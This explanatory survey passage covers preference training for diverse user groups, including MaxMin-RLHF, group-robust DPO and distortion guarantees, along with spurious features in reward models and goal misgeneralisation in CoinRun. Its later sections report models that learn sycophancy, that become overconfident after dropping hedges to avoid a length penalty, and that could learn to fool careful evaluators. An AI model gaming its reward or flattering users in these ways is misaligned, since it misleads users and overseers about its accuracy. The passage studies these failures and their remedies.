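$$\text{need} > \frac{T}{r_g}$$

With r_g = 1 for one group and 0.8 for another, patients in the second group must be 25% sicker to qualify. Cost is a fixed label, and accounting records show it fairly accurately. Even if a model predicted cost perfectly for every patient, the unfair threshold would remain. Group DRO would not help, because it would only make the cost predictions more accurate for the worst group.

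Changing the target, for instance to the number of chronic illnesses a patient has, does help, but the new target also involves a judgement. A patient with one severe illness may need more help than a patient with three mild ones, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most from extra care. The health system can learn from medical records who has which illness, but it still has to decide which patients should come first.

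## What happens when groups of people want different answers?

If groups of people want different answers, a model that treats everyone alike has to disappoint some of them. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users (group A) want response 1 to a certain prompt and 20% (group B) want response 2. A user's satisfaction is 1 if they get the response they want and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot gives response 1 with probability q and response 2 the rest of the time, group A's average satisfaction is q, group B's is 1 − q, and the average over all users is 0.2 + 0.6q.

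| Policy | Group A | Group B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always response 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Response 1 in 80% of cases | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Each response half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The response that the user's group wants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Of the policies that ignore the user's group, always giving response 1 has the highest average, while mixing the responses equally has the highest minimum. Only a policy that depends on the user's group can avoid this trade-off. Ordinary preference training usually produces a policy close to always giving response 1.

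### From recorded choices to a trained policy

Preference training starts from records of which of two responses a person chose. The usual model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

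With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

RLHF first fits a reward model to the recorded choices. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_R(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

It then looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training:

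$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and λ sets the price of moving. (Most papers write β for λ, but research on distortion uses β for something else.) As *BA-DPO* (2026) sets out, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

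Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

DPO uses this solution in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z(x). The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

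$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\lambda h_\pi)\big],\qquad h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The size of each training step is proportional to the probability that the policy's implied rewards still give to the wrong choice.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose that in the 80/20 example everyone always chooses the response they want. The reward model fits these choices best when it predicts response 1 with 80% probability, which takes a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. At that gap, each of group B's choices contributes a gradient four times as large as each of group A's, in the opposite direction, but group B makes a quarter as many choices, so the gradients cancel. The fitted reward describes someone with a fairly mild preference for response 1, though no user has one. *Distortion of AI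 Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this invented person a "mythical user".

The second stage of training magnifies the majority's lead when λ is below 1. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy favours response 1 by odds of 4^(1/λ) to 1. With λ = 1, it gives response 1 80% of the time, matching the population. With λ = 0.5, this rises to 94%, and with λ = 0.1, the odds are more than a million to one.

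Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a lower limit on how badly a single reward misrepresents a group. If φ* are the parameters of the single reward, φ_u* are those of group u's own reward, and η_u is the group's share of the feedback, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

D bounds the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. It is the same for both groups, so the limit for a 20% minority is four times the limit for the 80% majority.

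From this they derive what they call an impossibility result. A group gets less reward from single-reward RLHF than it would from a policy trained for that group alone, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive. Matching a policy trained for one group is a demanding standard. In the 80/20 example, no policy that ignores the user's group could meet it for both groups, however many rewards the developer fitted.

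They also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to play two groups of people with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the groups and tested how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
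| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy had already occurred at a ratio of only 2:1, where it was slightly below random guessing. A group whose preferences conflict with those of a larger group can therefore get poor accuracy even when it isn't rare.

### Maximising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, gives each group its own reward r_u and maximises the lowest expected reward:

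$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This objective follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. The method needs to know which choices came from the same person, but not which group the person belongs to:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups.
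2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's recorded choices.
3. Refit each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, update the policy to raise that reward, and repeat.

Step 4 resembles the updates on the worst group alone that Sagawa and colleagues had found unstable in some image and text settings.

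In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that the method can account for a minority's preference, but because a review can easily be both positive and short, the experiment does not test what happens when groups' preferences are incompatible.

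A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2 and three pairs of simulated groups. By the fourth round of clustering, the method had sorted every person correctly. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the figure for group A, then for group B.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
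|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When group A supplied ten times as much data as group B, training on a single reward left group B worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF trained its reward models on equal numbers of people from each group, so the fair comparison is with a single reward trained on 1:1 data. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for group B is 2 to 8 points higher, a much smaller lead than it has over the single reward trained on 10:1 data. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

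### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, without a reward model. They first add the user's group to the prompt, for example by naming the user's country. If x_g is the combined prompt, the reward becomes r(x_g, y), so the same question can have a different best answer for each group. If D_g contains group g's recorded choices, averaging the DPO loss over all the data would again favour the largest group, so they minimise the largest group loss instead:

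$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g}\alpha_g\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)$$

The weights α_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. The objective is the same as group DRO's but with a different loss, and the training algorithm raises the weights of high-loss groups with the same exponential update. The algorithm draws examples in proportion to group size and scales up the losses of small groups to compensate, whereas group DRO draws each group with equal probability. For convex losses, such as when only the last layer is trained, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap to the best worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The guarantee weakens as the smallest group's share of the data falls.

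Group-robust DPO and group DRO have matching formulas but solve different problems, because the DPO policy receives the user's group as input and group DRO's classifier does not. On Waterbirds, the group includes the bird type, so giving it to the classifier would reveal the correct label, which is the same for every user. With group-robust DPO, the policy can learn one answer for users in Japan and another for users in Egypt.

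Ramesh and colleagues prove that if a policy is flexible enough to have any response probabilities for any prompt, the one that maximises the lowest penalised group reward is the same as the one that ordinary RLHF would find. A question with "Japan" added and the same question with "Egypt" added are separate prompts, so improving the answer to one doesn't worsen the answer to the other, and there is no conflict between the groups to resolve. Taking the maximum over groups instead protects against a model with limited capacity and data learning some groups' preferences poorly, because those groups are rare or their preferences are hard to learn.

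The 80/20 example shows what effect the maximum would have if the policy's input did not include the group. Suppose the policy's implied rewards predict that response 1 is chosen with probability p.

| Training | p | Loss for group A | Loss for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, group hidden | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Group-robust DPO, group hidden | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either method, group in the prompt | near 1 for A, near 0 for B | near 0 | near 0 |

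Two groups can have equal losses but unequal satisfaction. A prediction of 0.5 means h_π is zero, so the policy gives the two responses the same relative probabilities as the reference did. If the reference gave response 1 in 90% of cases, the robust policy would too, and group B's satisfaction would be 0.1.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with two groups and 300 recorded choices. They compared it with ordinary training and with fixed weights that correct for group size. When the groups differed only in size, the method did only slightly better than fixed weights, but it had a much lower worst-group loss when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

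The real-data test used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. If the data contain only one choice for each pair of responses, DPO can keep lowering its loss by making the chosen response ever more likely relative to the rejected one. IPO prevents this with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed margin between the two responses.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on data from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who picked each option. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. The chosen response was the country's most popular option, and the rejected one was another option picked at random. Over five runs, group-robust IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst country than ordinary IPO, and its losses were more even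 across countries.

The method gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's order of countries. Japan had the most data, and China, which had the least, was among the countries where the model did better. The extra weight therefore seems to have compensated for difficulty rather than size, which fits the account of what the maximum does when the policy sees the group. The evidence is limited because a tenth of the data was used for testing, which left 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. One question therefore changes a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

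### What comparisons leave out

Preference training can also fail to maximise average satisfaction, because a recorded choice shows which response someone preferred but not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. In their model, each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The higher β is, the more reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

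$$\frac{\max_{\pi}\ \text{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\text{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\text{learned}})}$$

Every policy here treats all users alike and must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 2 means that another such policy would have given users twice as much utility on average.

Suppose a prompt has many possible responses and β = 5. One response, a, has a utility of 1 for 20% of users, who get nothing from the other responses. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and a utility of 0.1 from each of the other responses. When a is compared with another response, the minority chooses a 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are also even. The average utility is 0.20 for a and 0.08 for any other response, but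 if each user makes only one comparison, even unlimited data would not reveal which response is a.

With a small enough utility for the majority and enough responses, the loss approaches a limit that no method can beat from one comparison per user:

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

The table gives this limit for several values of β. It also gives RLHF's highest possible distortion without a KL constraint, which is at most D(β)².

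| β | Chance of choosing a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF, no KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The problem gets worse when people choose more consistently. If people sometimes choose the response they like less, how often they do so indicates how close the utilities of the two responses are. Perfectly consistent choices don't provide this information.

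Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays within D(β), the best possible limit, whatever the reference policy, the KL constraint and the choice of which responses people compare. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a distortion of at least about β when β is large. With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially with β.

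This failure can occur with only three responses. Suppose again that β = 5, and that 97.5% of users have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while 2.5% have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. If nearly all the recorded comparisons involve c, the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Response b wins 3.14% of these comparisons and a wins 3.00%, so b gets the higher reward. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, the KL constraint keeps the trained policy away from it. Training on a single reward then leads the policy to settle on b, which favours the 2.5% at the expense of everyone else. The average utility is 0.025, compared with 0.195 for a, a loss by a factor of nearly 8. The same construction with β = 10 and a much smaller minority gives a factor of over 600.

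*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. In the three-response case, c dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The paper also analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards. It found that in a representative setting the distortion is of the order of βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two response distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is of the order of β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

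In the standard recipe, the compared responses come from the reference model, so the extreme mismatch is avoidable. It becomes more likely when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's outputs. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually break RLHF. This conclusion is about average utility, so a minority could still be served badly.

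### A guarantee for every group

In the 80/20 example, always giving response 1 has a distortion of 1, since no fixed policy has a higher average, but group B gets nothing. NLHF would choose this policy too if no constraint prevented it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare each group's utility with what the best fixed policy for that group would give it. If W_k is the average utility of group k, its distortion is

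$$\text{Dist}_k(\pi)=\frac{\max_{q}W_k(q)}{W_k(\pi)}$$

where q is any fixed policy that satisfies the KL constraint. Their policy, like group-robust DPO, knows which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, which makes the problem harder. A young coffee expert belongs to both the young and the experts but gets only one policy, and K overlapping groups can form up to 2^K combinations, many with too few people to learn from.

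Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each group. In each round, it takes one user, mixes the policies of that user's groups according to their weights, and records one comparison by the user. It then updates the policies and weights of those groups. The final policy is the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

For each group k, Brodkey and colleagues limit how far people in the group could prefer any fixed policy to the learned one. With a chosen level of confidence, the probability that the fixed policy wins minus the probability that it loses is at most

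$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\,p_k}}+\frac{8RH}{T\,p_k}$$

T is the number of comparisons and p_k is the group's share of users. R is one less than the number of responses if the method chooses the comparisons using its current policy. H depends on the confidence level and the KL constraint, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups has little effect unless the new groups are small.

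As ε_k shrinks to zero, the upper bound on every group's distortion approaches D(β), which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. Every group therefore gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the population. No method can give a better guarantee if group membership carries no information about preferences.

The guarantee is better when a group's members largely agree. Suppose that, at β = 5, members would get an average utility of 0.90 if each received their own favourite response, and 0.85 from the best single policy for the group, a shortfall of 0.05. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the group loses at most D(β) − 1 times this shortfall, or 0.08. Its utility is then at least 0.77 and its distortion at most 1.10.

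They tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The six overlapping groups were everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The ratings served as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated choice, and the ratings of other people measured the results. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen kinds of people. These are the average distortions in the worst group, when choices always followed the ratings:

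| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using the groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The 0.20 difference between GLHF and NLHF on coffee has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25. Comparing the two versions of GLHF shows that most of the gain comes from using the groups. But handing out coffee at random protected the worst group almost as well as GLHF did, and better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those two methods raised average utility but lowered it in several subgroups. Random choice did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were false and few of the simulated people liked them.

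The theorems do not explain these results. D(β) is infinite when choices always follow utilities, and the coffee study had too few people for a useful limit on ε_k. With about 3,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, even for the group containing everyone. When Brodkey and colleagues made the simulated choices noisier (β = 4), the distortions on coffee were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. They chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved tenth of the data, so the advantage could be smaller for groups that a developer picks without doing so.

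### Should the worst-off group decide?

When a policy has to treat everyone alike, maximising the minimum can give a small group something close to a veto. In the 80/20 example, the equal mix remains the max-min policy even if group B shrinks from 20% of users to 0.1%. Average satisfaction then falls from 0.999 to 0.5 to help one user in a thousand.

A group can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose group B's satisfaction is 0.5 with response 1 and 1 with response 2, while group A's is still 1 and 0. The max-min policy gives response 1 two thirds of the time, and both groups have an average satisfaction of 0.67. If group B claims that its satisfaction with response 1 is 0, the policy gives each response half the time. Group B's true average satisfaction rises to 0.75, and group A's falls to 0.5.

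One reply is to soften the objective. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the pure maximum may be too conservative, and propose mixing it with a weighted average of the group losses:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g$$

In the 80/20 example with the groups hidden and μ_g equal to each group's share of users, the prediction p is 0.8(1 − χ) until χ reaches 0.375, and stays at 0.5 after that. A developer can therefore choose any compromise between 0.8 and 0.5, but the method provides no way to tell which one is right, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ open.

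Another option is to set a minimum satisfaction for each group and maximise the average while meeting those minimums. Brodkey and colleagues describe one such method by Latham and Moharrami. With a minimum of 0.2 for group B, the model would give response 1 in 80% of cases, and average satisfaction would be 0.68.

*Random dictatorship* reaches the same policy by picking a user at random and following that user's wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Each group's influence is proportional to its size, so a group with 0.1% of users decides the outcome in 0.1% of cases. This removes the veto, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants strong protection for small groups.

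Personalised answers avoid the conflict, as long as an answer affects only the person who asked. They cannot help a website decide whether to remove a comment, because the website has to keep or remove it for everyone.

A more basic objection is that finding the worst-off group requires comparing satisfaction between groups, which can't be done from their choices alone. Adding the same amount to all of a group's rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, but it can change the max-min policy. If group B's rewards in the 80/20 example are 0.4 and 1.4 instead of 0 and 1, its members make the same choices, yet the max-min policy gives response 1 in 70% of cases instead of 50%. MaxMin-RLHF compares group rewards directly, so its results depend on how the developer sets each reward's zero point.

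The DPO loss does not have this problem, because the added amount cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. But it measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how satisfied the group is. Groupwise distortion compares each group's outcome with the best that group could get, so doubling all of a group's utilities does not change it, but adding a constant to them does. If a group's best policy gives it 0.8 and the learned policy gives it 0.4, its distortion is 2, and adding 0.2 to every utility reduces that to 1.67. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same β. If one group chooses more carelessly than another, its preferences will look weaker than they are.

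Averaging utilities also requires comparisons between people, since someone has to decide whether one user's gain outweighs another's loss. But the zero points do not affect how averaging ranks policies, because adding a constant to one group's utilities raises every policy's average equally. They can affect the ranking under max-min, so anyone who prefers max-min has to defend a judgement about which group is worse off in absolute terms. This judgement is sometimes easy, as when one group gets dangerous advice and another gets a dull writing style.

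People within a group may also disagree. The test on GlobalOpinionQA used the most popular option in each country as the chosen response, even if most people there had picked something else. A policy could match the most popular option in all five countries and still ignore a large minority in each.

Disagreement within a group also distorts the training weights, much as noisy labels do in group DRO. The lowest possible average DPO loss is 0.67 for a group whose members split 60 to 40 on every question, and 0.20 for one that splits 95 to 5. Group-robust DPO can therefore keep giving more weight to the divided group while the more united group's loss stays well above its minimum. Brodkey and colleagues point out this weakness and avoid it by comparing each group with its own best fixed policy.

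Smaller groups can reduce the disagreement, and GLHF makes it easy to add overlapping ones as long as each has enough members. Clustering people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, can find divisions that demographic categories miss, but it needs several choices from each person. Brodkey and colleagues also describe a method by Halpern and colleagues that needs neither predefined groups nor the identities of the people choosing. It learns a collection of reward functions, so that if 30% of people prefer one response to another, about 30% of the functions score that response higher. This preserves a record of the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how a model should use it when everyone has to get the same answer.

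## Where do robustness and alignment to preferences coincide, and where do they conflict?

Robust training and preference training have the same goal when people want accurate answers and a model fails to give them because it relies on a shortcut. They conflict when people approve of a wrong answer or reject something an accurate system does.

### Shortcuts in a reward model

A reward model is a kind of classifier whose input is a prompt with two responses and whose label is the response that a person chose. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, because good answers often contain more detail, the model can lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores, just as a bird classifier can by using the background. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists length and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they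 are right) among the spurious features that reward models rely on. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than chance in the hard tests that control for style.

Calling length spurious requires judgement, because some people may want longer answers. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as spurious if changing it while holding the core features fixed would not change people's preferences. Yet one of their examples is annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses of equal quality. Those annotators' preferences do depend on length, so someone has to decide that this is a bias the model should not learn.

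Their analysis of DPO shows when a policy will rely on such a feature. Take a simple policy with one core feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. For each recorded choice, subtract the rejected response's features from those of the chosen one. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences in quality and length, in units that make the average squared difference 1 for each. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences, and λ the price of moving away from the reference policy. As long as the policy's scores stay small, DPO settles on this weight for length:

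$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

With λ = 1, ρ = 0.5, and average differences of 0.30 in quality and 0.25 in length, the weight is 0.47 for quality and 0.27 for length. More data of the same kind would make the estimates of these averages more precise but would not change the averages themselves, so the reliance on length would remain.

If the average difference in length were 0.15, the two terms would cancel and the weight would be zero. The weight would also be zero with unlimited data if people chose by quality alone, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy could measure quality perfectly. A correlation between length and quality therefore causes lasting reliance on length only if annotators also favour length for its own sake or the policy's features capture quality imperfectly. Both conditions seem likely in practice.

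### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is tie training. They add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, and pick the "winner" at random. This resembles pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds. If m is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses, and d is the difference in their spurious features, the average gradient from a tie is

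$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The gradient is zero when the policy scores the two responses equally. Otherwise, training adjusts the spurious weights to bring the scores closer together. In tests on large language models, tie training reduced reliance on spurious features without lowering accuracy on familiar data.

Ties differ in how much they help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) prove that if the spurious differences follow a bell-shaped distribution like that of the original data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is its reward difference. A tie with a reward difference of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5. Choosing ties this way, or by an estimate of their influence that takes more computation, reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random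 selection did, but with fewer ties.

To make a tie, a developer has to know how to change the spurious feature without changing quality, which is much like knowing in advance which groups to label. Someone also has to recognise when two answers are equally good. In the discussion of their post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the method's inventors agree that it cannot improve on the best available measure of quality. If that measure is whether an answer looks good to a careful reader, ties can reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but the model can still learn to fool the careful reader.

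### Robust training when preferences shift

In an early attempt to bring invariance into RLHF, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) changed the training of the chatbot's policy rather than the reward model. They had no group labels, so they trained a classifier to divide the chatbot's responses into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. They then trained the policy to maximise average reward minus a penalty for the variance between the groups, and relaxed the KL penalty on the harder group to let the policy explore more there.

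They used the new method to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked people to compare its responses with those of models trained in other ways. The table gives the share of comparisons the new method won, then the share it lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a fixed KL penalty | 38.7% / 25.8% | 28.5% / 10.8% | 37.1% / 20.2% |
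| DPO | 30.5% / 26.5% | 30.3% / 13.2% | 32.1% / 22.3% |

Most of the gain came from the variance penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, removing the penalty reduced the win rate over standard RLHF on harmful requests from 40.4% to 31.1%. However, a policy can also reduce the variance by doing worse on the easier group (levelling down), and overall win rates would not reveal this. The same reward model also scores both groups, so if it overrates long answers equally in each, the penalty has no effect on that error.

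Later methods change the preference loss itself. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst expected DPO loss over all distributions within some distance of the training data. One version, KLDPO, approximates this by giving each recorded choice a weight that grows exponentially with its loss ℓ_i:

$$w_i\propto\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$$

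With τ = 0.01, one of the settings the paper uses, a choice with a loss 0.02 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. For simple policies, the paper proves that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the amount of data, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

In one test, GPT-2 was trained on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated with preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the preferences moved away from it, while the robust versions of DPO stayed fairly stable.

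A larger test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Compared with DPO, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so they measure how preference training affected the model's abilities, not whether the model would suit people with different preferences. The training preferences also came from a reward model, not from people.

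Giving more weight to high losses has the same drawback here as in classification, since a high loss may come from a neglected preference or a bad record. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address this for training data that mix human-preferred responses with machine-written ones. They train classifiers to estimate how much each example resembles the human-preferred responses, and multiply its loss by that estimate before applying DRO. These are win rates for the language model Mistral-7B on dialogue, using a training method called LIRE that ranks several responses at once:

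| Version of LIRE | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% |
| DRO only | 65.0% |
| Weights from the classifiers only | 80.8% |
| Both | 84.0% |

DRO alone made the model worse, and most of the improvement came from the classifiers. The gain was unusually large for this combination of model and task. On summaries, the full method lowered the win rate from 82.5% to 81.0%. A classifier trained on typical preferred responses could also put minorities at a disadvantage by giving little weight to an unusual but genuine preference.

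### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token, or piece of a word, in the response. They repeated the training with four random seeds for each size of penalty. These are the results without a penalty and with the largest one:

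| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this partly to hedging. Phrases that express doubt lengthen a response, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so dropping those phrases both reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only that and length would have judged the correction successful.

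They also prove that no test confined to a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a real correction from this kind of substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. This is because the policy produces new responses after training, and the spurious features may be related differently in those. A developer therefore has to train a policy or select responses with the corrected reward model, then measure several features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even the test they recommend covers only the features that someone chose to measure, much as worst-group accuracy covers only the defined groups.

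### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. In the original version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on this version and then played levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the end of the level, but often missed the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

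The end of the level plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds. It accompanies the coin in training and seems easier to learn. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images show a bird on the "wrong" background, but the original game has no levels with the coin elsewhere. Reweighting cannot help because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. The reward was also correct throughout training, since the agent was rewarded only for what the designers wanted.

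More varied training levels do help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. In almost all of those training levels, the coin is at least slightly away from the end. Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels without telling it when it has succeeded. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way went for the coin, while a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels ran past it.

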